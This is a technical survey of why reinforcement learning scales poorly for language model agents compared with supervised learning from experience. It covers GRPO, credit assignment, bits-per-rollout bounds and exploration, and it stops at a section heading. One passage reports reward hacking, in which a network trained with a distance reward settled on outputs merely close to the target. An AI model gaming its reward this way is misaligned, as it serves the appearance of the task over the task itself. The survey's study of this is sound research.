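# Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Agents: Why It Is Hard to Scale, and How Its Sample Cost Compares with Supervised Learning from Experience

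## How language model agents are trained by reward and by example

A language model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns. It writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the output is added to the text the model uses to write its next command. Developers improve such agents in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies the text the model should have written, and the model learns to predict it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). That text may come from a human expert or from experience, which is the stored record of what an agent did and how the environment responded, including failures.

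Training by reward and training by example need very different amounts of trial and error. The difference began to matter much more in 2025, when RL on tasks with automatically checkable answers became a main way of improving models. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of that period's progress in reasoning to RL. In its comparison, DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its counterpart after RL, scored 71.0. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the gain from V3 to the more fully trained DeepSeek-R1 was much smaller, from 42.0 to 49.2. In mathematics training of this kind, each attempt is one answer to one question. An agent's attempt takes longer and uses more resources, and on a large coding task it can take hours (*SPROUT*; Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

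### One rollout, from bug report to test result

In *MCP-Universe RL*, for example, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix bugs in code repositories. Each task pairs a real GitHub issue report with a container, an isolated machine image that holds the repository as it was before the bug was fixed. Each task also has a set of tests that the agent never sees. The agent's only tool is a command shell.

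The first observation is the instruction and the issue report. Suppose the report describes a date parser that crashes on 29 February. The model writes its reasoning about where the parser might be, then an action, such as a search for the function's name. The surrounding program runs the search and appends the matching file names to the model's input. The model then reasons further, prints a file, makes an edit, and perhaps writes a small script to check whether the crash is gone. This continues until the model submits its repair or runs out of turns. An evaluator then runs the hidden tests in the same container and returns 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

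Everything from the issue report to that final number is one rollout. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* explains that each rollout needs its own container because the agent changes files as it works, and rollouts that shared an environment would spoil one another's results. Luo and colleagues ran eight rollouts per task. Over 60 training steps, the pass rate (the probability that one rollout succeeds) rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43, and the average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens.

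A sparse reward arrives only at the end of a task, often as success or failure. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with partial credit, which is the fraction of tests that pass. A patch that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 under partial credit and 0 under the sparse rule. Partial credit provides more information for training, but it risks rewarding a patch whose whole approach is wrong.

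When reward is sparse, the trainer has to work out which of many actions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment. An agent may find the right file within three commands and then ruin the patch with a careless edit on turn 40, and the score of 0 applies to both the good search and the bad edit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, regard credit assignment as the main obstacle to RL on long tool-using tasks.

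### From a score to a change in the weights

The RL methods that developers use on language models belong to one family, the policy gradient. "Policy" is the RL word for the model in its role as a chooser of actions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, write the gradient for repository repair like this:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

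Here $J$ is the average reward that the trainer wants to raise, $\tau$ is a rollout and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. The agent takes action $a_t$ at turn $t$ in situation $s_t$, which includes the conversation so far. A model with weights $\theta$ gives that action probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. Moving the weights along the gradient of this probability's logarithm makes the action more likely. The trainer multiplies that gradient by the reward minus a baseline $b$ and sums the results over the rollout. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimated gradient of $J$ less noisy without changing its average. Trainers mask out the shell's output, so only tokens that the model wrote enter the sum.

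The formula shows the credit assignment problem. $R(\tau)-b$ has no index $t$, so the same number multiplies the term for every turn of the rollout, including both the search and the careless edit. If the reward is pass or fail, it provides at most one bit of information about the whole attempt.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for single-answer mathematics, gets its baseline by running the same task several times. The weight on rollout $i$, its advantage, is its reward minus the mean of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

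$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Suppose four rollouts attempt the date parser and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful rollout, including useless detours, and, with a third of the weight, lowers the probability of what it wrote in each failed one. Some trainers score failure as −1 instead of 0, as *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) does for bug repair. Under GRPO the advantages stay the same, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel the change.

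If all four rollouts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The task then contributes nothing to the update, even though the trainer has run four full rollouts. Four successes cancel in the same way, but that is less of a loss. Groups with no success are common on hard tasks. If every task in Luo and colleagues' run had started at the average pass rate of 0.11, and rollouts were independent, then $0.89^8$, or 39%, of the groups of eight would have contained no success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the true share higher. Larger groups help, but they use many tokens because agent rollouts are long. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question with a cap of 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 65,000 tokens. Eight bug-repair rollouts at 33,000 tokens each come to about 264,000.

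Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, uses a critic instead of the group's mean. The critic is a second network that learns to predict the final reward from each point in a rollout, so the advantage can differ from one token to the next and one rollout per task is enough. However, the trainer must store and train the critic, which is typically about as large as the agent's own model.

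GRPO became popular in large part because it saves memory, but developers of long-running coding agents have partly gone back to critics. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives several reasons, including that a critic can assign credit turn by turn, so training can penalize a faulty tool call without penalizing the whole rollout. Wolfe quotes the developers of GLM-5.2 on a problem with comparing rollouts. When very long sessions outgrow the model's input, the system splits them into summarized pieces, and rollouts of the same task then yield different numbers of pieces that no longer line up for comparison. A critic also provides a training signal when every attempt at a task fails. If it predicted 0.1 and the result was 0, training makes that rollout slightly less likely, though this gives no information about what would have worked. Whether long tasks need a critic is not settled.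 Pu and colleagues kept GRPO for tasks of up to 50 turns, increased the group size to 32 rollouts, and got strong results.

### Learning from a target text

The supervised loss is simpler. Given situations $s_i$ and a target action $a_i$ for each, the trainer minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i}\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Gradient descent on this loss follows the same $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ as before, with a weight of 1 on every target. *DeepSeekMath* puts SFT, PPO and GRPO under one formula in which only the source of the text and the weight on it vary. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats SFT as a special case of RL in which the reward is zero unless the model's output matches the target exactly.

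The algebra is right, but it leaves out the difference that most affects how many samples each method needs. RL can only reinforce what the model writes. If the correct fix has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a rollout, it will take about a million rollouts to see it. SFT trains on the fix directly and raises its probability at once, with a correction at every token. However, SFT needs a target worth copying, which can come from four sources.

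Agents that learn by example are traditionally trained on expert demonstrations, in which a person or a stronger model performs the task and the trainer records each step. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that good demonstrations are costly to collect and cover a narrow range of situations. They also contain no mistakes, so an agent that makes one ends up in a situation the data doesn't cover, and its errors compound.

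An agent can learn from its own successful rollouts without an expert. The trainer samples attempts, keeps the ones that pass and fine-tunes on them. This gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, which is close to GRPO without the updates that make failed attempts less likely. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments with a small model on single-answer mathematics, training on-policy, on outputs from the current model, clearly beat training off-policy, on outputs from the starting model. The two performed similarly at first, and the gap appeared later in training. With either kind of data, the method depends, as RL does, on coverage, the probability that the starting model already gives to good answers, because without successes it has no examples to train on.

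The environment's responses can also serve as training targets. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent booking a flight on a website enters an invalid date, and the page returns an error message. The trainer then has the model predict that message from the page and the action. The loss has the same form as before, with the next observation in place of the action. RL masks these observation tokens out of its loss. This training needs no reward, and the model can learn as much from a failed action as from a successful one, but it directly learns how the website behaves. Learning to book the flight takes a further step, which in Zhang and colleagues' procedure is ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations.

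The last source is an improved decision that a model writes in hindsight. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to each turn of recorded rollouts. A "teacher" copy of the model, with a digest of the whole experience in its input, writes the decision it would now make, and a "student" copy learns to produce that decision without the digest. This technique is called context distillation. Failures are useful here because they show the teacher what to avoid. In a variant by Zhang and colleagues, the agent tries alternatives to an expert's action, compares the results, and explains in writing why the expert's choice was better. The agent is trained to produce both the explanation and the expert's action, so this version still needs demonstrations.

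### Three costs that move separately

"Sample-efficient" is an ambiguous term because training an agent uses at least three resources: environment samples, computation, and human or expert data such as demonstrations. Following Gou and colleagues, an environment sample here means one complete rollout in the real environment, however many turns it takes. Computation means the processor time spent generating text and updating weights.

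Fine-tuning on demonstrations needs no environment samples during training and relatively little computation, but it can still be the most expensive option if each demonstration takes a specialist an afternoon. By contrast, RL on bug repair needs no demonstrated repairs, but somebody has to assemble repositories with working tests, and the agent must make thousands of attempts.

RL methods that use the same number of rollouts can need very different amounts of compute. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model in three ways, each with 24,000 training rollouts of repository repair. Plain GRPO took 188 hours on H100 processors and solved 36.4% of SWE-bench Verified. A version that also scored intermediate steps took 233 hours and solved 39.1%. Their own method returns to selected points in a rollout, tries a different action there and plays it out to the end. It took 321 hours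 and solved 41.7%. These replays, up to four per rollout, run in the real container, so the count of 24,000 also understates how much the method uses the environment. Plain GRPO given the same wall-clock time as the replay method solved only 36.7%, so longer training alone does not explain the gain.

By contrast, reexamining old experience uses more teacher-written text to avoid new rollouts. Gou and colleagues' record of software tasks held 61.7 million tokens, and in their largest setting the teacher wrote about 172 million more, 2.79 times the size of the record, without any further rollouts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the environment. A container with a test suite is easy to run again, so letting the agent try once more may take fewer resources. Gou and colleagues are instead thinking of cases such as a proposed battery material that a laboratory must synthesize and measure,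 or a legal analysis that a qualified lawyer must read before anyone can score it.

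## How much one rollout can teach: the information argument

When each rollout requires synthesizing a battery material or an afternoon of a lawyer's time, the cost of training depends mostly on how many rollouts the agent needs, which depends on how much it can learn from each. Information theory gives an upper bound, measured in bits, on how much the agent can learn from a reward. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

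### The ceiling for a pass-or-fail reward

Learning that an event with probability $q$ has happened is worth $-\log_2 q$ bits, so surprising news is worth more than expected news. An agent with pass rate $p$ succeeds with probability $p$, and that news is worth $-\log_2 p$ bits. It fails with probability $1-p$, and that news is worth $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The average over the two is the entropy of the reward:

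$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It never exceeds 1 bit, and it reaches 1 only when the agent succeeds half the time.

Now suppose the trainer gives the agent a successful attempt to copy, one that the agent might have produced itself. Only a fraction $p$ of the agent's attempts succeed, so choosing the example from those provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, however long the text is.

| Pass rate | Bits from a successful example | Average bits from one pass-or-fail reward |
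|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.11 | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 0.00002 |

At a pass rate of 0.5 the two are equal. At 0.01 the example is worth 82 times as much as the reward.

Above a pass rate of 0.5, the reward carries more information than a successful example by this measure. At 0.9, the reward averages 0.47 bits and the example 0.15. This comparison is misleading when a question has exactly one right answer, because $-\log_2 p$ covers only the case where the model's most likely answer turns out to be right. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three candidate answers, seeing the right one gives 1.49 bits on average, while sampling one and learning whether it is right gives 0.91. The verdict can never give more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out the verdict. When many different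 attempts would pass, as with a bug fix, the reward can carry more information than the example. An agent that nearly always succeeds learns most from its rare failures, and a set of successful examples contains none.

The maximum information from several rollouts of one task can also be less than one bit per rollout. If a mathematics problem has one right answer and eight attempts give eight different answers, at most one of them passes. The rewards then have only nine possible patterns and carry at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits instead of eight. This limit does not apply to bug repair, since many different patches can pass the same tests.

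### Bits per token

Entropy limits how much an agent can learn from each environment sample. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) applies the same reasoning to computation. It compares RL with pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

A language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, so seeing the actual token provides at most about 16 bits of information. If the model's predictions already reflect how common each token is, the gain falls to about 11 bits. Late in pre-training, when the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits. As a check, he assumed that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ weights, occupying about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens,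 which gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

For RL on reasoning problems, Ord started from the length of DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME problems, about 12,000 tokens each in the first version and 23,000 in a later one. One reward per answer then gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, he used tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In these tests, OpenAI's o3 could use about 16 million tokens of input and output per task, and it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that an attempt at such a task needs about a million output tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. Compared with 3 bits per token, these rates are about 30,000 times lower for reasoning and 3 million times lower for agents.

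The million is a guess about training at the frontier, but we can calculate from measured values for the bug-repair run by Luo and colleagues. At the starting pass rate of 0.11, the reward carried at most 0.50 bits per rollout of about 13,000 tokens. At the final pass rate of 0.43, it carried at most 0.99 bits per rollout of about 33,000 tokens. The upper limit on information per rollout roughly doubled, but the rollouts grew so much longer that the limit per token fell by about a fifth.

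Ord's round numbers assume a 50% pass rate, as he notes. A low pass rate reduces the information per rollout, and therefore per unit of computation, however short the rollouts are. An agent that passes 1% of million-token tasks gets 0.08 bits per million tokens. An extreme case is using RL to teach an untrained model the next word of a sentence. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, the model would need about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of guessing the right one at least once, whereas in supervised learning it sees the word the first time. If each tenfold rise in pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, an agent spends most of its training at pass rates so low that rewards carry almost no information. That premise is less certain than the rest of the argument, because the known scaling laws describe prediction loss, not pass rates.

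Low pass rates also make the updates erratic. Under GRPO with groups of eight and a pass rate of 0.01, 92% of groups contain no success and contribute nothing to the update. A lone success in a group of $n$ always gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.65 here, while each failure gets −0.38. The occasional success therefore pushes the model strongly towards whatever that rollout happened to contain. So besides getting few bits from each rollout, the trainer has to average over more rollouts to find a useful update direction.

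Ord's numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A graded reward could carry more than 1 bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value, since whether the agent completed its task nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely does. To reconcile the low numbers with RL's success, he suggests that RL teaches narrow skills in depth and that the shortage of information will appear as a lack of breadth. Counting bits cannot test that hypothesis. A fixed gap in bits per token also doesn't determine how performance grows with more training. Ord estimates that separately in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, where he finds that it takes 10,000 times the RL compute to match the gain from 100 times the compute at answer time. Counting tokens also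 makes RL look slightly more efficient than it is, because generating a token takes more processor time than training on one that already exists.

### How much weight capacity the rewards can fill

If rewards carry so little information, RL should not need many trainable weights to learn from them. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) made this argument and tested it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains a small adapter, which adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. The inner dimension these two matrices share is called the rank. At rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

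One of the lab's training runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, that is at most 320,000 bits, or about one bit for every ten parameters in the adapter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. The lab predicted that a low-rank adapter could replicate this training.

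In RL on mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In supervised learning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, now recommends small ranks for RL based on this argument.

The match fits the theory, but it could easily have occurred even if the theory were wrong by a good margin. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity by training adapters to memorise random tokens, which contain no patterns to exploit. Adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a very small model, and rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 3 million parameters holds 6 million bits. Each rollout in the lab's run could have supplied almost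 19 bits before the adapter was full, so the experiment cannot distinguish 1 bit per rollout from 10.

The same measurements weaken Ord's check on GPT-4. Training all the weights of the very small model stored about 4 bits per parameter, whereas Ord counted the 30 or so bits that a weight occupies on disk. If the lower figure holds for large models, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.4 bits per training token. That would make the gap, which is a factor of tens of thousands or more, about eight times smaller.

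### Two tests of the gap

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a direct test prompted by *LoRA Without Regret*, trained a small neural network to memorise one random number between 1 and $N$. Each of the 60 training runs used one of three signals: the number itself, a right-or-wrong reward, or a reward that grew as the guess came closer.

| Size of range ($N$) | Episodes with supervised learning | Episodes with right-or-wrong reward | Episodes with distance reward |
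|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | more than 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | more than 10,000 |

Supervised learning needed two episodes regardless of $N$. With the right-or-wrong reward, the number of episodes grew as $N^{0.89}$. The network needed more than $N$ episodes at every size, whereas blind guessing would find the number after $N$ tries on average. So the network did worse than random search, although the write-up cites the exponent below 1 as a sign that it did slightly better. A fixed overhead that matters most when $N$ is small would also produce an exponent below 1.

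The distance reward did far worse, although in principle it carries more bits. According to the write-up, the network converged on outputs that were only close to the target, a form of reward hacking. In a follow-up with a language model and LoRA adapters, only 3 of 120 runs converged, and none of those three used supervised learning. The successful test therefore confirms the arithmetic of guessing for a network that starts with no knowledge, which is the worst case for RL.

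Tan and colleagues ran the comparison on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained the same adapter with SFT and with GRPO on single-answer tasks, and planted secrets in one of the training sets, such as a made-up user's two-digit code. The model could learn a secret only from training on it. SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in eight-digit identifiers. GRPO stored none of the bits in either. The model trained with GRPO never produced a correct eight-digit identifier. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, it generated 1,536 answers, and between 0 and 10 of them matched. SFT stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared only four times.

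On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already, both methods ended at about 94% accuracy. Tan and colleagues measured how many more bits each adapter saved on its training answers than on similar unseen ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples and GRPO about 57. GRPO's figure is above zero because the model already gave the right answer most of the time, and each reward reinforced that whole answer. RL can therefore store answers that the model often produces, even though the ceiling restricts learning of answers that it rarely produces.

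### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the arithmetic is correct, but the bits differ in how relevant they are to the task. Predicting text provides many bits, but most concern wording, formatting and incidental facts, while the reward's single bit concerns only whether the attempt succeeded. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of signal and noise. With $k$ attempts at a problem, RL receives at most $k\cdot H(R)$ bits, where $R$ is the reward. But features of an answer that go with success recur among the rewarded attempts, while irrelevant features cancel out as the model keeps resampling. An SFT example has no such label, so the model has to store both useful and incidental features. The addition experiment supports this argument, since SFT stored three times as much about its examples but was no more accurate.

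This matters for Ord's ratios, which compare all the information in a stretch of text with the information in a reward about success. A successful rollout of 33,000 tokens may hold tens of thousands of bits, but for an agent that already passes half the time, it is worth only 1 bit for success on this task, the same as a reward. Counted this way, a target has no advantage over a reward at a 50% pass rate and an 82-fold advantage at 1%, rather than 30,000-fold or 3 million-fold. The larger ratios are still relevant for breadth, since text that is incidental to one task may be useful for another.

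Morris and colleagues' experiments on mathematics show that a very small change to a model can be useful. They trained adapters of many sizes, down to a single parameter. An adapter with 13 parameters takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. They report that training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while SFT at the same size reached 83%. The 76% baseline is in some doubt, because elsewhere in the paper the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. Averages over six mathematics tests are a safer guide. On those tests, the untrained model averaged 40.3%, the model with 13 trained parameters 50.1%, and a model with all 7.6 billion parameters trained 55.2%. The 208-bit adapter therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge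 and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found something similar outside mathematics, in programming, general-knowledge questions and database queries. They trained a teacher model with RL, then trained a student to imitate it while allowing only a tiny change to the student's weights. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' performance, and their updates compressed by a factor of 14,796 on average. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives the compressed size as a few kilobytes.

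On the mathematics tasks, students trained on a teacher's token-by-token corrections earned about 10% more reward than students of the same size trained directly with RL for the same number of steps. So the change an agent needs may be tiny but still take a long search to find, and a sparse reward makes that search slow.

RL often improves a strong model noticeably within tens of training steps and transforms it within a few thousand, which pre-training never does. Supporters of RL also point to this speed, but a single step can use hundreds of attempts. Ten steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5,120. The gains also come on tasks that the starting model sometimes solves, where the bound on information per attempt is highest. The bound allows fast progress when a few hundred bits are enough, but it leaves little hope for RL on a skill that the model lacks altogether.

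A rare success does provide far more than one bit. In the table above, a one-in-a-million success provides about 20 bits. But the agent also has to make the other 999,999 attempts, each of which teaches it almost nothing, and the full million yields about 21 bits. The bound is an average over all attempts, so it already includes the rare success. Fine-tuning an agent on its own successful rollouts has the same limit. It provides a target for every token, but the agent wrote those tokens itself, so only the choice of which rollouts to keep adds information.

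Intermediate rewards raise the limit on how much information one rollout can provide. A single pass-or-fail signal carries at most 1 bit, but a checker that passes or fails each of $T$ steps can deliver up to $T$ bits. Partial credit on ten tests has eleven possible scores, so it can carry up to 3.5 bits. However, it is hard to make the extra bits useful. In Li and colleagues' bug-repair experiments, scoring intermediate steps helped only modestly. In the memorisation test, the distance reward carried more bits but made learning far slower.

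### The text that the update leaves out

In single-answer mathematics, a policy gradient update from one attempt can carry at most one bit of information about the task, because the model wrote the entire attempt itself and only the reward came from outside. The gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable weights, but multiplying the reward by a long vector adds no information about the task.

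In an agent's rollout, the shell output, web pages and error messages come from outside the model, so the one-bit limit does not apply to them. A policy gradient uses this text only indirectly. The trainer masks it out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict it, but it still serves as context for the agent's next action. If the agent reads about a command-line option, uses it and succeeds, training reinforces using that option in that situation. Some information from the environment gets into the weights this way, but only through actions the agent took, and mostly when the rollout as a whole went well.

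Failed rollouts lose the most information. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that in training on code, a pass-or-fail reward shows that a program failed but not where or why. The rollout itself often contains both. Suppose the agent working on the date parser runs its own check for 29 February, and the shell prints the number of the line that crashed and the type of error. At 3 bits per token, Ord's figure for ordinary text, a 50-token message holds about 150 bits. Many of those bits concern phrasing, but the line number alone carries more information than the final reward. If the agent then gets the patch wrong while another attempt in its group succeeds, GRPO discards the message and lowers the probability of the command that produced it.

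## Exploration in large action spaces: what the theory shows

An agent must try a good action before a reward can reinforce it. Exploration is the search for such actions. The theory of exploration is about how many attempts an agent needs to find one, and whether a better search method could do it in fewer.

### Why the number of possible actions is the wrong measure

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{10}=10^{50}$ possible ten-token commands. In classical RL theory, the data an agent needs grows with the number of actions. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) shows that a learner that treats every situation and every action separately needs on the order of $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ observed steps, where $S$ is the number of possible situations, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in a task,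 and $\varepsilon$ the allowed shortfall from the best possible result. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With $A=10^{50}$, such a learner could never collect enough data.

A pre-trained model has much less to search, because it gives almost all its probability to a tiny part of this space. If its uncertainty averages 3 bits per token, Ord's estimate for ordinary text, a ten-token command has 30 bits of uncertainty. That is equivalent to choosing among about a billion equally likely commands, many of which may work equally well. The difficulty of exploration therefore depends on how likely the model is to write a command that works. A task is easy if one in five of the commands the model writes works, even when $10^{50}$ are possible, and a task with only two possible actions is still hard if the model almost never picks the right one.

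### Reliability over fifty steps

This chance falls quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent needs 50 steps and gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others, its pass rate is $q^{50}$. The table also shows the share of 16-rollout groups that would contain at least one success.

| Reliability per step | Pass rate over 50 steps | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | over 99.9% |
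| 95% | 7.7% | 72% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

When the success rate per step drops from 95% to 87%, a difference that would hardly show on a single step, the share of training groups containing a success falls from most to almost none.

Real errors are not independent. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained grade-school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next question. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains. It solved 35.1% and 20.1%. They attribute the difference to skills that only longer chains need, such as keeping track of intermediate results. These tasks called for a single answer, but an agent can also do better than the formula predicts, because it can notice that a command failed and try another.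 For agents, the reliability in the table therefore has to mean the chance of avoiding a mistake that is never repaired.

### When every rollout in the group fails

At a pass rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. The trainer must still generate and score all of these groups, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more tasks until the batch has enough useful groups, which increases the number of rollouts.

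A group is uninformative if its rollouts all succeed or all fail, so at a pass rate of $p$, a group of size $G$ is wasted with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted. They also calculated that a group needs 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, and 69 at 5%, to give 95% of the update that a very large group would give. *DRIFT* (2026) sets a looser standard, that at least 80% of groups should contain both successes and failures, which holds for pass rates between about 18% and 82%. Luo and colleagues' bug-repair run started below this range, at 11%, and ended inside it, at 43%.

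Larger groups do not reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a rare success. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's average update shrinks in proportion to the pass rate as the pass rate approaches zero. At a pass rate of 0.1%, an agent needs about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one success on a task. At 33,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 100 million tokens.

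The failures that GRPO discards can be quite different. In one case from *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a model with a code interpreter failed the same task eight times. Four rollouts used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth ran out of tokens after one failed call. The other three used all eight turns and settled on a program with a faulty design. These failures need different remedies, but GRPO's update was exactly zero.

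### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much of this search cost any method has to pay. In their setting, the trainer wants a high reward but pays a penalty for moving the model away from where it started:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

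Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their output probabilities differ. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving, so a small $\beta$ allows behaviour that the starting model rarely shows. The policy that maximises this objective, $\pi^\star_\beta$, multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any response $y$ to any prompt $x$:

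$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose one response is correct and earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the starting model writes the correct one with probability 0.001. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes it 95.7% of the time, which is 957 times as often as the starting model, so the coefficient is 957. That is close to the 1,000 draws the starting model would need on average to produce the correct response. A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage. With $\beta=0.2$, the penalty for changing the model is so strong that the best policy writes the correct response only 12.9% of the time, and the coefficient falls to 129. The coefficient can never exceed $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, because no response's probability rises by more than that factor.

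Apart from constants, one quantity sets the minimum cost of two different things:

$$\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\ \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}$$

Passive exploration means sampling from the current model and hoping that something good turns up. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of scored attempts this takes for Online DPO, a method that trains on comparisons between pairs of the model's own responses. In its example there are two possible responses, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. With a KL penalty weight of $\beta=0.01$, Online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for about 134,000 rounds. The proof does not cover PPO or GRPO, but Foster and colleagues also count PPO as passive, and the same reasoning applies to any method that samples only from its own policy.

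Foster and colleagues proved that the same quantity is a minimum for the number of samples any algorithm must draw from the model, even if it explores deliberately, with two impractical exceptions. In their proof, one response earns a reward, and the starting model is unlikely to produce it. An algorithm can keep sampling from the starting model until that response appears, which takes about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws. The exceptions are to search blindly through settings of the model's parameters, which takes exponentially long when there are many parameters, or to score at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text.

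### Fewer scored attempts for more computation

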